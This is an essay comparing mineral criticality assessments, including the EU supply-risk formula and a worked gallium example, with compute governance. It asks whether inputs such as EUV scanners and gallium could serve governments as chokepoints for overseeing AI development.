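# Applying mineral criticality assessment to find chokepoints for compute governance

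## What criticality assessments and compute governance each try to do

A criticality assessment rates raw materials by how likely their supply is to fail and how much damage the failure would do to a given user, most often a national economy. Governments use the ratings to decide which metals to stockpile, which mines or recycling plants to support, and where to fund research into substitutes. Compute governance is a much younger field that comes from AI policy. "Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models, which specialised chips in data centres provide. Compute governance means overseeing AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting those chips. Both fields deal with supply chains in which a large industry depends on a few producers for something essential. Mineral analysts want supply to continue, while writers on compute governance want to know where a government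 could monitor it, attach conditions to it or cut it off.

### How governments came to rank minerals

People worried about particular materials before they had any method for ranking them. The Strategic and Critical Materials Stock Piling Act of 1939 introduced the term "critical material" into US law without explaining how "critical" differed from "strategic". Most assessments now follow a method that goes back to the National Research Council's *Minerals, Critical Minerals, and the U.S. Economy* (2008). The Council, part of the US National Academies, convened nine experts because its earth-resources committee thought the national debate had neglected how mineral shortages would affect different parts of the economy. Their report kept "strategic" for military needs and used "critical" more broadly, to cover civilian industry as well.

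To count as critical, a mineral had to perform an essential function for which few or no satisfactory substitutes exist, and its supply had to face a high probability of restriction. The experts plotted these two conditions on a chart called the criticality matrix, with the impact of a restriction on the vertical axis and its likelihood on the horizontal axis. The closer a mineral is to the upper right corner, the more critical it is. The experts insisted that criticality was a matter of degree, though they accepted that officials would want a list with a cut-off.

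Using two axes separates a mineral's importance from the risk to its supply. Copper is essential to the economy, but the experts did not call it critical because they judged its supply secure. Platinum-group metals were a different case because carmakers had no viable substitute for them and could not build catalytic converters without them. The National Research Council also concluded that heavy reliance on imports is a weakness only when something else makes those imports fragile, such as when they all come from one or two politically unstable countries.

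Time matters on both axes. The longer a user has to adjust to a restriction, the smaller the harm, because, as the National Research Council noted, engineers given enough years can usually find or develop a substitute. A mineral's position on the matrix therefore depends on how long users are assumed to have to adjust, and also on when the assessment is made. Of the eleven minerals and mineral families that the experts tried out on the matrix, five landed in or near the critical zone: indium, manganese, niobium, the platinum-group metals and the rare earths. Gallium did not, but by 2021 it was on the United Kingdom's critical list.

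Other governments took up the idea quickly. *Review and development of the methodology and data* (Josso, Lusty and colleagues, 2023), written for the British Geological Survey, traces how it developed. The European Commission published five assessments between 2011 and 2023, increasing the number of candidate materials from 41 to 87. A Japanese government technology agency rated 39 minor metals on 12 indicators in 2009 and classed 14 as "important". US law requires the federal government to redo its analysis at least every three years. The US list grew from 35 entries in 2018 to 50 in 2022, largely because officials began to count the rare earths and platinum-group metals individually. The UK's 2021 assessment took six weeks, covered 26 candidates and found 18 critical.

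The resulting lists differ a good deal. Josso and colleagues cite a comparison of 25 studies that together named 74 materials as critical; indium appeared in all 25 and copper in just one. Some of the spread comes from changing markets and better data, but much of it arises because whether a material is critical depends on whom the assessment is for. Canada and Australia export minerals and list those they could profitably supply to the world, while importers such as the UK and South Korea look for materials they might lose access to.

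### The four steps of an assessment

Criticality assessments have no standard procedure, but *Selecting and prioritizing material resources by criticality assessments* (Helbig, Schrijvers and Hool, 2021) describes four steps for a coherent one: goal and scope, indicators, aggregation, and interpretation. It illustrates them with an imaginary small manufacturer in Europe that wants to know whether copper and indium are critical to its business.

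The company starts by setting the *goal and scope*. It has to decide which risk it cares about, since losing physical access to a metal, facing volatile prices for it and suffering a scandal over how it was mined require different remedies. It also has to decide how far up its supply chain to look. A complete assessment would cover every stage from the refinery to its direct suppliers, but few companies know their supply chains that well.

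The next step is to choose *indicators*, the measurable quantities that stand in for the risk. If the company fears losing access, an obvious choice is the diversity of supply, often combined with the political stability of the producing countries. This choice is appealing partly because many metals have up-to-date public figures on who mines them, which a small firm can afford to use. Indicators unrelated to the chosen risk should be left out, even if the data are easy to find.

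*Aggregation* combines several indicators into one score. An assessor can multiply them, take a weighted average, or use only the worst one, and can then set a threshold above which a material counts as critical. These choices affect the result, and a later assessor who sees only the final score cannot tell why a material scored badly. Helbig and colleagues therefore see value in showing the separate indicators too.

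In the last step, *interpretation*, the company asks how much its conclusion depends on the earlier choices. For example, indium may come out as critical and copper as not critical, but with a range of uncertainty around copper that crosses the threshold. This step matters because the data are poor. Josso and colleagues point out that figures on trade, recycling and substitution for minor metals are often old or missing, and that assessors fall back on expert judgement.

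The four steps aren't limited to minerals or to users who fear a shortage. The first step requires only a user and a purpose, so in principle the user could be a regulator and the purpose oversight.

### Why compute attracts regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and skilled people to combine them. Compute has been especially important for the most capable models. The compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, while the performance a developer could buy per dollar took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending more and connecting more and more chips. Besides being important, compute has four properties that, according to the paper, make it governable.

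Compute is *detectable*. Large-scale training happens in industrial buildings that need planning permission, cooling and a lot of electricity. A 20,000-chip cluster described in the paper would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. An inspector can find most data centres of this size in satellite images, though an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site. But most data centres also run plenty of work unrelated to AI, so the inspector would need the operator's records to learn what the chips were doing.

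Compute is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, by disconnecting it if necessary. A chip that is busy with one customer's work is also unavailable to others. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

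Compute is also *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

Finally, compute has a *concentrated supply chain*. A few firms dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machinery used for both, and newcomers face very high costs and long delays. Sastry and colleagues argue that this concentration strengthens the other three properties, but accept that it could weaken as the industry changes.

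The authors think these properties could help a government do three things. It could see who is developing advanced AI, for example through a registry of chips or a duty on cloud companies to report very large customers. It could influence who gets compute and for what. It could also enforce rules, for instance by requiring chips to have built-in physical limits on how many can work together. The authors do not all agree on which of these measures would be wise. They warn that such controls could threaten privacy and would concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. The case for governing compute is also weaker for the use of AI than for its development, because a finished model can run on relatively little hardware without a regulator knowing.

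Detection, exclusion and counting mostly concern finished chips, while concentration concerns the factories and suppliers behind them. Mineral analysts have worked hardest on measuring concentration, so it is the natural place to look for anything their methods can offer compute governance.

### From raw materials to a working AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the calculations that AI models require, and no company makes one alone. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) traces an accelerator from specification to data centre and finds a network of specialised industries. Citing the OECD, Marciniak notes that chip production can take more than a thousand process steps and that some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

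Refined materials and gases come first. Helium, for example, carries heat away from the silicon during processing without reacting with it. Refined gallium goes into semiconductors for power conversion, radio and optical links, so it matters more to the equipment around an accelerator than to the accelerator's own silicon circuits. Gallium has no ore deposits of its own. As Akimitsu (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence*, it is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, so its supply depends on refiners choosing to recover it. Even when such materials cost very little, a shortage may delay production, because chipmakers demand extreme purity and take a long time to approve a new supplier.

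Wafer makers, including the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, produce the thin discs of ultra-pure silicon on which chipmakers build circuits. Engineers at firms such as NVIDIA, or at cloud companies developing chips for their own use, design the circuits. They rely on *chip-design software*, which lays out billions of transistors and simulates and checks the design before manufacturing. The main vendors are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Switching vendors is hard because the software, the engineers' skills and the factory's technical specifications all have to fit together.

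Lithography then transfers the design to the wafer. A machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and later steps etch the pattern into the layers below. The most advanced chips need *extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners*, made by the Dutch company ASML. These scanners use light of very short wavelength to print the finest features. A factory also needs machines that deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer, which come from other specialist firms in the United States and Japan.

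Logic fabrication repeats these steps layer by layer until the wafer holds finished processors. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this for many of the firms that design advanced chips but own no factories, including NVIDIA. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories.

The processor needs memory that can exchange data with it quickly enough to train and run large models. *High-bandwidth memory* does this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it. *Advanced packaging* then joins processor and memory into a single unit with very dense connections. Packaging was once a routine last step, but it now affects how fast the unit runs, how much power it uses and how many expensive parts are scrapped.

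Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the packaged units on boards and build them into servers. Data-centre operators then connect the servers with switches and optical cables. Even at this stage, a shortage of network or power equipment can leave delivered accelerators idle.

Marciniak cautions against concluding that one country dominates this chain. Whoever controls one step still depends on the others. American designers depend on Asian factories, which depend on ASML, which depends on its own suppliers of optics and lasers.

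### A buyer's method in an overseer's hands

The six italicized inputs differ in kind. An EUV scanner is a machine that lasts for years, advanced packaging is a manufacturing service, high-bandwidth memory is a component in every accelerator, and design software comes under a licence that the vendor can decline to renew. Only gallium and helium resemble what criticality assessments normally rank. A useful comparison would have to put all six on a single scale of oversight leverage, meaning how far control of an input lets a government or coalition see, set conditions on, or stop the building and use of large AI systems.

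No published study appears to have used a full criticality matrix to find chokepoints for compute governance. Akimitsu does part of this by measuring market concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain on a common index. But concentration is only one of several indicators, and Akimitsu focuses on the vulnerability of the AI economy, which is still a buyer's concern. A buyer who learns that an input is critical will look for a second supplier or stockpile it, while an overseer wants those options to be unavailable to others. It is therefore unclear whether a method built to warn buyers of shortages can also be used to identify where an overseer should act.

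## How a criticality score is calculated

The European Union's method is the easiest to examine in detail, because the European Commission publishes its formulas and nearly all the figures behind its scores. Blengini, Blagoeva and colleagues (2017) presented the formulas as instructions for assessors in *Methodology for Establishing the EU List of Critical Raw Materials*. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1252 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) then made essentially the same method law.

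The European Commission gives every material one score for supply risk and another for economic importance, both on a scale from 0 to 10. A material counts as critical if its supply risk is at least 1.0 and its economic importance at least 2.8, after rounding to one decimal. The Commission does not rank the materials that pass. *Study on the Critical Raw Materials for the EU 2023* (Grohol and Veeh, 2023) applied the method to 70 candidates, mostly using average data for 2016 to 2020, and 32 passed both tests. The Commission also listed copper and nickel, which fell below the supply risk threshold, because it had separately classed them as "strategic" for green, digital, defence and space technologies.

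The Regulation contains the resulting list of 34 critical raw materials. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, marks the Regulation as changed, but dates its current consolidated text 3 May 2024, before the Commission's December 2025 RESourceEU plan for raw materials.

### Supply risk

In simplified notation, the formula for supply risk is:

Supply risk = [W × IR/2 + E × (1 − IR/2)] × (1 − R) × S

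W is the concentration of world supply, and E is the concentration of the EU's supply (domestic production plus imports). IR is import reliance, R is the recycling rate, and S is a substitution index.

Both W and E are versions of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when there is a single supplier. The EU version uses the shares of countries, and it multiplies each squared share by a governance score and a trade factor:

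W or E = sum of (share² × governance × trade) ÷ 10,000

The governance score comes from the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which the Commission rescales so that a higher number means worse government. In the 2023 assessment, Finland had 1.47, the United States 2.68, China 5.68 and the Democratic Republic of Congo 8.22. A complete US monopoly would therefore give a concentration of 2.7, and a complete Chinese monopoly 5.7. The formula uses countries' shares, so it doesn't measure concentration among companies. Grohol and Veeh mention this weakness for nickel, whose mines are spread over many countries but may have fewer owners.

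The trade factor is 1 for a country that exports freely and 0.8 for EU members. An export tax adds between 0.1 and 0.3, unless a trade agreement with the EU cancels it. A quota or ban adds the fraction of world production that the country is holding back, so a total ban by a country with 90% of production would give 1.9. Blengini and colleagues left out export licences because they are hard to quantify, although governments usually use them to control exports of sensitive technology.

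Import reliance determines how much weight the formula gives to the concentration of world supply and of EU supply. It is the EU's net imports divided by the sum of its domestic production and net imports. The two count equally when the EU imports everything, and only EU supply counts when its net imports are zero. The formula includes EU supply because the EU often buys from different countries than the rest of the world does. For example, China produces 76% of the world's silicon metal, but the EU's largest supplier is Norway. The formula also includes world supply, partly because it is the steadier measure, since the countries exporting to the EU can change quickly. If trade data are missing or poor, the assessors use world supply alone.

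Recycling then reduces the score. R is the end-of-life recycling input rate, the share of total material input that comes from recycled discarded products. Tungsten's rate of 42% lowers its supply risk by 42%, while gallium's rate of zero leaves its risk unchanged. The method treats recycled material as free of risk. Grohol and Veeh concede that this may be unrealistic, but they lack the data to estimate a separate risk for recycled material.

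The last term, S, covers substitution. For each use of a material, the assessor estimates how much of that use proven substitutes already on the market could take over. If nobody knows, the assessor assumes that the material keeps half of the use and that the substitutes divide the other half equally. Each substitute gets three marks between 0.8 and 1, based on whether the world produces more of it than of the original material, whether it was on the previous critical list, and whether miners produce it as a main product or only as a by-product. The geometric mean of the three marks applies to the substitute's part of the use, and the rest counts as 1. Even an ideal substitute lowers supply risk by at most 20% for the part it covers, or 10% for the whole use under the half-and-half assumption.

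Some materials have separate figures for mining and refining. For these, the assessors score both stages and keep the higher score, because a metal mined in many countries may be refined in only one.

### Economic importance

Economic importance has a simpler formula:

Economic importance = sum of (A × Q) × S

A is the share of the material used by a given industrial sector, and Q is that sector's value added, roughly the value of its output minus the cost of what it buys from other businesses. S here is a different substitution index, based on cost and performance. A substitute that works as well and costs no more gets 0.7, while one that works less well at more than double the cost gets 1. To put the result on a scale of 0 to 10, the assessor divides it by the value added of the largest manufacturing sector and multiplies by ten.

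The sectors are broad. The EU's statistical classification puts chips in the same sector as computers, instruments and other electronic and optical products, which together had a value added of €77.0 billion in the 2023 data. Machinery and equipment, the largest manufacturing sector, had €204.2 billion.

Annex II of the European Union's Regulation defines Q as a share of the total economy, while the guidelines by Blengini and colleagues scale it by the largest manufacturing sector. The 2023 scores and the threshold of 2.8 fit the guidelines, because dividing by the whole economy would produce far smaller numbers.

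### Gallium from input data to score

Gallium is a good worked example because it is used in semiconductors and has few suppliers. The calculation below is an illustrative reconstruction from the inputs Grohol and Veeh published.

| Step | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of world supply (W) | China 93.8%, Ukraine 2.2%, Russia 1.9%, others 1% or less | 5.00 |
| Concentration of EU supply (E) | China 71%, United States 10%, United Kingdom 9%, others 2% or less | 2.91 |
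| Blend by import reliance | Import reliance 98%, so W × 0.49 + E × 0.51 | 3.94 |
| Recycling | Rate 0%, so × 1 | 3.94 |
| Substitution | Index 0.98 | 3.86 |

The result rounds to 3.9, the published score. Nearly all of it comes from China. China's share of world supply alone contributes 0.938² × 5.68, or 5.00. The other producers together add less than 0.01, because the shares are squared and small shares therefore count for very little.

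For economic importance, the study assigns 70% of gallium to integrated circuits and 5% to solar cells, both in the electronics sector. The remaining 25% goes to lighting, which belongs to the electrical equipment sector, whose value added is €89.4 billion. The weighted average value added of the two sectors is €80.1 billion. Dividing this by €204.2 billion and multiplying by ten gives 3.92. Multiplying by the substitution index of 0.98 lowers the score to 3.8, compared with the published score of 3.7.

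The reconstruction isn't exact on supply risk either. China's share of the EU's gallium supply is 71% in one part of the study and 69% in another, and using the lower figure would reduce the score to 3.8. Differences of this size don't matter for gallium, which is well above both thresholds, but they could change the result for a material that passes by 0.1.

Gallium's supply risk was 1.3 in the 2020 assessment. According to Grohol and Veeh, it later tripled because production became more concentrated in China and a major European producer stopped. Germany had ended its production in 2016, but the assessment averages five years of data, so such a change can take years to fully affect the score.

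The trade factor can also change the score substantially. If China banned all gallium exports and the supply shares in the formula stayed the same, China's trade factor would rise from 1 to 1.94, and gallium's supply risk would rise from 3.9 to about 7.5. Gallium would be classified as critical at either score.

### How chipmaking inputs scored in 2023

Grohol and Veeh assessed several other materials that chipmakers use. The table compares their scores with those from 2020.

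| Material | Supply risk, 2020 | Supply risk, 2023 | Economic importance, 2020 | Economic importance, 2023 | Critical in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 1.3 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Germanium | 3.9 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Silicon metal | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Helium | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Indium | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 | No |
| Neon | not assessed | 0.7 | not assessed | 3.1 | No |
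| Krypton | not assessed | 0.7 | not assessed | 3.3 | No |
| Xenon | not assessed | 0.8 | not assessed | 3.1 | No |

Helium was on the EU list in 2017, dropped off in 2020 and came back in 2023. Its supply risk was the same in 2020 and 2023, but its economic importance rose because value added had grown faster than average in the sectors that mattered most to its score: basic metals, fabricated metal products and "other manufacturing". Electronics was not among them. Helium thus returned to the list without any finding that chipmakers needed it more or that it had become harder to get. It passed the threshold by only 0.1, about the size of the unexplained gap in gallium's economic importance.

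The Regulation requires assessors to correct for structural or statistical changes that affect all materials at once. That clause would not obviously cover helium, whose score rose because some sectors grew more than others.

Neon, krypton and xenon were new candidates in 2023. Producers separate all three from air, and the study lists chipmaking and lasers among their uses. All three met the threshold for economic importance but not for supply risk. Their import reliance was zero, so the formula used only the countries that supplied the EU, not world supply. For krypton and xenon, these were mostly Germany and France, which are well governed and have the lower EU trade factor.

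The study puts neon's import reliance at zero, yet nearly all the suppliers it lists are outside the EU: Switzerland (51%), Ukraine (14%), Trinidad and Tobago (12%) and Russia (11%). Both could be true if the EU re-exports as much neon as it imports, because import reliance is a net figure. But the data are weak. The trade figures come from a customs code that covers several products, so experts had to divide them by product, and the world production figures come from an older report. Switzerland's excellent governance score of 1.49 also keeps neon's overall score down, but trade data of this kind record where a shipment came from, which may not be where the gas was separated. The overall score of 0.7 is therefore poor evidence that neon's supply was safe.

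In 2023, indium fell below both thresholds after being critical in every earlier assessment. The assessors used only world supply in 2020, about half of which comes from China. In 2023 they added EU supply, most of which comes from France and Belgium. An illustrative recalculation of the 2023 supply risk using only world supply gives about 1.5, well above the threshold. The published score of 0.6 is therefore due more to the change in data than to changes in the indium market. Germanium's score more than halved for the same reason, even though China still refined 83% of the world's supply.

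Indium's economic importance fell because the assessors obtained better figures on how European industry uses it. About 60% of the world's indium goes into indium tin oxide, a transparent conductor for flat screens. No company in the EU makes indium tin oxide, so the assessors set that use to zero, and the world's main use of indium had no effect on its European score. This is correct for an assessment of the EU economy, but the score doesn't measure how much the world's screen makers depend on indium.

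### Why an essential input can score low

Neither EU formula includes a material's price or what manufacturers spend on it, so being cheap does not directly lower a material's score. The problem is that the formula for economic importance averages the size of sectors, weighted by where the material is used, but has no term for how much of a sector's output would stop if the material ran out.

This limits the economic importance score of any material used for chips. In an illustrative calculation, a material that goes entirely to the electronics sector and has no substitute scores 77.0 ÷ 204.2 × 10, or 3.8. It cannot score higher even if every chip factory in Europe would close without it. A material used only by carmakers could score 9.5, even if they needed it only for decorative trim. The substitution index narrows this gap only a little, because it can cut economic importance by at most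 30%. An irreplaceable material therefore scores at most 1.4 times as much as an easily replaced one with the same uses.

Another problem is that the score gives little weight to a material's use in chips when the material has large uses elsewhere. In the EU, 2% of silicon metal goes to electronics, compared with 54% to chemicals and 38% to aluminium alloys. Under the formula, electronic uses contribute less than 0.1 of silicon metal's 4.9 points for economic importance, so it would still be rated critical if chipmaking disappeared from Europe.

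The other uses can also bring a material's score below the threshold. Jewellery accounts for 85% of gold use and electronics for 13%. Jewellery falls under "other manufacturing", which has a value added of only €45.9 billion. Gold scores 2.4 for economic importance, so it would stay off the list however risky its supply became.

The formula also counts only the value added by European industry. If every advanced chip factory in Taiwan depends on a gas, that does not raise the gas's score, because the output of those factories is not part of any EU sector. EU electronics companies may well rely on Taiwanese chips, but the formula covers only the materials that EU manufacturers use directly, not those used to make the finished products they import.

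Low value affects a criticality assessment indirectly, by weakening the data. Customs authorities have little reason to give a small trade its own code, and producers in a small market can often keep their figures confidential, so assessors are left with data as poor as the data for neon.

### The Yale and US designs

In the best-known academic alternative, *Methodology of Metal Criticality Determination* (2012), Graedel and colleagues at Yale University scored metals from 0 to 100 on three axes. Two of these, supply risk and vulnerability to a supply restriction, resemble the axes of the earlier matrix. The third, environmental implications, measures the damage that producing a kilogram of the metal does to human health and ecosystems.

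The Yale group included geological factors in supply risk, such as how long known reserves would last and how much of a metal's output is a by-product of mining something else. The EU formula includes neither of these, though it does check whether a substitute is a by-product. The Yale group also provided separate versions of its method for a company, a country and the world, so the same metal can have a different score for each.

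The Yale method measures a metal's distance from the origin of the three-dimensional chart, rescaled to a maximum of 100, rather than setting a threshold on each axis. For example, a metal that scored 60 on both supply risk and vulnerability and zero on the environmental axis would score 49 overall. If it also scored 60 on the environmental axis, its overall score would rise to 60, although its supply would be no less secure. The method suits a user who cares about environmental harm in itself, or sees it as a likely cause of future restrictions, but is less helpful to someone who only wants to know whether deliveries will continue.

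The United States has changed its method more than once. For the 2018 list, officials relied mainly on the concentration of world production and the country's dependence on imports, along with expert judgement. For the 2022 list, the US Geological Survey combined three indicators, each scored from 0 to 1. Disruption potential covers the concentration of foreign production and producing countries' ability and willingness to keep supplying the United States. Trade exposure is the country's reliance on imports. Economic vulnerability depends on how much each industry spends on the mineral relative to its profits, and on how much that industry contributes to the economy. The agency took the geometric mean of the three and recommended minerals that scored at least 0.40. A mineral could also qualify if its US supply chain depended on a single domestic producer. The agency judged minerals with too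 little data case by case. For the 2025 list, the government switched to an economic model.

Under the 2022 design, unlike the EU's, a low price reduces a mineral's criticality score. If chipmakers spend almost nothing on a gas compared with what they earn, their vulnerability to it appears small. That is reasonable for a price rise, which they could easily afford, but how much they spend on the gas doesn't determine whether a factory can run without it.

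The geometric mean also makes the whole score zero if any one indicator is zero. For example, the United States exports more helium than it imports, so its trade exposure is zero, and helium left the US list in 2022. The EU, which imports 94% of its helium, put it back on its own list a year later.

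## What changes when the goal is oversight and not security of supply

A criticality score measures a buyer's exposure to a supply failure, while oversight depends on leverage over the people who need the input. A buyer's exposure often gives someone else leverage, but the score doesn't show who has it or whether they could use it.

EUV scanners show how the two goals differ. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker, so under the EU formula the whole supply is domestic and import reliance is zero. If we assume, for illustration, that the Netherlands has the same governance score as Finland (1.47) and that scanners have no substitutes and no recycling, their supply risk would be 1² × 1.47 × 0.8, or 1.2, less than a third of gallium's 3.9. If ASML moved to China, the score would rise to 5.7. The world would still have one supplier, but the EU would have lost its control over the machines,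 so the score would rise as the EU's leverage fell.

### Translating the formula

Each term of the formula therefore needs a new meaning. The translation below is illustrative, since no published assessment appears to use one.

| Term in the EU method | For a buyer | For an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Squared shares of all producing countries | Combined share of the governments willing to act together |
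| Governance | Bad government raises the score | Capable, cooperative government raises the score |
| Trade factor | Export restrictions raise the score | A working licensing system raises the score |
| Import reliance | The buyer's own reliance on foreign supply | The overseen party's reliance on supply it doesn't control |
| Recycling and substitution | Ways for the buyer to cope | Ways for the overseen party to escape |
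| Economic importance | Value added of the industries that use the input | Share of large-scale AI computing that would stop |

Concentration still matters, but the HHI does not depend on which countries are the suppliers. If three countries each made a third of an input, the HHI would be 3,333, a third of the maximum, even though the three would control the whole supply if they acted together. An overseer should therefore add its coalition members' shares together before squaring them.

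An assessment for oversight measures the reliance of the overseen party instead of the buyer's. That party may be a foreign state or a domestic company, and its reliance can differ greatly from one stage of production to the next. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) found that 65% of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese chip subsidies went to factories and 17% to chip designers, but only 8% to equipment and materials. A country that spends this way comes to rely less on imported chips and more on imported machines. Other countries depend on China for gallium because China refines nearly all of it, so they cannot use gallium to oversee Chinese developers, though China could use it against theirs.

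If economic importance means the share of AI computing that would stop without an input, the size of the industries using that input no longer matters. Nor does their spending on it, because, as Akimitsu argues, the danger is losing the input, not paying more for it. The share also has to be measured over a set period, because some losses take effect much faster than others. Khan compares photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires, to ink cartridges. A factory without fresh photoresist soon loses output, while machines already installed could take years to fail. Denying new EUV scanners would limit only the future growth of advanced production and would stop none of today's AI computing. Losing gallium would affect the power supplies and optical links around accelerators, and the effect on AI computing would depend on stocks of those parts and alternatives to them.

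An overseer benefits from a government that can license exports, inspect factories and punish violations, so reversing the sign of the governance indicator is not enough. In *Weaponised interdependence*, a study of how states use economic networks to coerce others, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a state needs jurisdiction over the network's central points and domestic institutions suited to using them. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, has its headquarters near Brussels, but the EU could direct it only when all member states agreed on formal sanctions, partly because the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office.

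The World Bank indicators behind the EU's governance score measure the general quality of government, which is a poor guide to this kind of capacity. China scores badly on them, but Henry Farrell, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes an entire regulatory system it has built to control rare-earth exports. Whether a government is cooperative also depends on who is asking. A Western coalition acting alone cannot count on Chinese suppliers, but they would be an asset under a US–China agreement, which Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a plausible basis for restraining AI development.

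The trade factor changes direction for a similar reason. The EU formula leaves out export licences, but an overseer would want them more than any other instrument because they let a government refuse one buyer, approve another and attach conditions for a third. The Dutch government used this power in 2019, when it declined to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV scanners to China.

Recycling and substitution count the same way for oversight as for security of supply, because both make buyers less dependent on the supplier. Marciniak adds that a chokepoint's strength also depends on switching costs, inventories, and the time it takes to approve a new supplier or build new capacity.

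### The nearest existing framework

Several of these considerations already appear together in a rubric for governments that fear economic coercion. Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026), in *Critical Conditions*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, offer US and allied officials a list of questions that covers raw materials, manufactured products and technologies alike. The questions fall into four layers:

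- **Geographic mapping:** where firms make and use the good, who owns those firms, and which tools, inputs and intellectual property they need.
- **Direct dependency:** whether an adversary has both the ability and the incentive to exploit a monopoly or a technological lead.
- **Indirect dependency:** whether an adversary could coerce, blockade or sabotage a friendly supplier, or whether that supplier's state might break down.
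- **Adaptive capacity:** how quickly the United States and its allies could adjust, and whether new suppliers would survive if the adversary later flooded the market.

The second layer differs most from minerals practice. It includes how much withholding the good would harm the adversary, how easily buyers could get it through neutral countries, whether a cut-off would push victims to diversify, and what happened the last time the adversary tried one. Under the fourth layer, evidence that a target has already adapted to a real cut-off outweighs any projection.

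Analysts rate each layer and then give an overall verdict. Bromley and colleagues presume most dependencies are of low or medium criticality and treat a high rating as exceptional. For instance, China refines about half the world's copper, but they rate copper low because China has to import copper concentrate and buyers elsewhere can draw on many mines, large inventories and established recycling. They rate gallium only medium overall, despite a high rating for concentration.

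The essay has no formula for combining the layers, so two careful analysts could reach different conclusions from the same answers. It also has no data or footnotes, because it was meant as a working tool for officials. A more basic limit for oversight is that the rubric is written from the potential victim's point of view. An overseer would have to reverse it, assessing its own costs in the second layer, whether the overseen party could put pressure on the government that hosts the supplier in the third, and the overseen party's ability to adapt in the fourth. Taiwan would rate worse than the Netherlands on the third layer, because China claims Taiwan and could blockade it.

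Even after this reversal, the rubric would not show whether an overseer could count the units or how many end up in AI systems. It also covers harm to people outside the dispute only briefly.

### EUV scanners and gallium compared

Minerals analysts estimate tonnes produced and traded, but an overseer needs to know where individual units went. Lithography scanners are well suited to this kind of tracking. According to Khan, chipmaking machines fill whole rooms and are easy to damage, and the vendor usually helps to install them. As of 2021, there was no precedent for anyone in China diverting such equipment from one factory to another. Counting a country's scanners also gives a rough upper limit on how many of the most advanced chips it can make.

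Gallium has none of these advantages. Traders can send it through third countries, and manufacturers can build it into components that nobody would think to trace. Nuclear inspectors do track uranium, another bulk material, to which Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips. But enriched uranium has a narrow set of uses, so a missing quantity is a warning, while a missing tonne of gallium may have gone into phone masts or car chargers.

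In a criticality assessment, an input scores higher when more of the economy depends on it. For an overseer, the same dependence counts against the input, because a restriction meant for AI developers would hurt everyone else who uses it. Scanners do badly on this test, since a general ban on them would also restrict chips for phones and personal computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind. AI chips' share of factory capacity is now much higher than those figures, because the chips are physically large and their production has grown a great deal since then. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, which is much easier to do for finished chips than for the machines that make them. Gallium does even worse than scanners, because it is also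 used in military radar, mobile networks and electric-vehicle charging.

Minerals formulas also have no term for retaliation. An overseer that cuts off one input must expect the other side to withhold a different one in response. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, China tightened export controls on several rare earths. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) describes how, within weeks, there was talk of cutting shifts at some factories in unrelated sectors such as electronics and specialised alloys. A coalition that denies scanners to China is exposed to this kind of response. If China withheld gallium, it would lose almost no money from the missed sales, but it would risk losing access to foreign chips and machines in turn.

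For scanners, the cost to the controlling side depends on which generations of chips its restrictions cover. The industry labels these generations in nanometres, with lower numbers for newer ones. Khan projected that in 2021 China would buy $7.5 billion of equipment for chips at 28 nanometres or below, $1.1 billion at 16 or below, and none at 5 or below, where manufacturers need EUV. Restricting EUV alone would have cost equipment makers nothing in projected sales, but Khan expected it to have a limited effect because China could still build factories for somewhat older generations. Extending the restrictions to those generations would slow China more but cost equipment makers more in sales.

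The last difference is that an overseer has to plan for how fast its leverage will fade after it uses it, while a buyer hopes that its supplier will never use its power. Bromley and colleagues report that Japanese firms and agencies built other supply chains and developed substitutes within several years of China restricting rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. Similarly, Farrell and Newman report that the Chinese government began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips after the United States moved to cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers.

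Leverage from EUV scanners should last longer than leverage from gallium. ASML and its partners spent decades and billions of dollars developing EUV. Khan estimated that China would need at least another decade to produce a commercial version and might never succeed, though that forecast is now almost six years old. Bromley and colleagues estimate that three or four gallium facilities in allied countries would cost $200 million to $500 million in total and reach a meaningful scale in three to five years. Those facilities might close if the gallium price later collapsed, so China could regain some of its leverage by selling cheaply.

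### Denying access and gaining information

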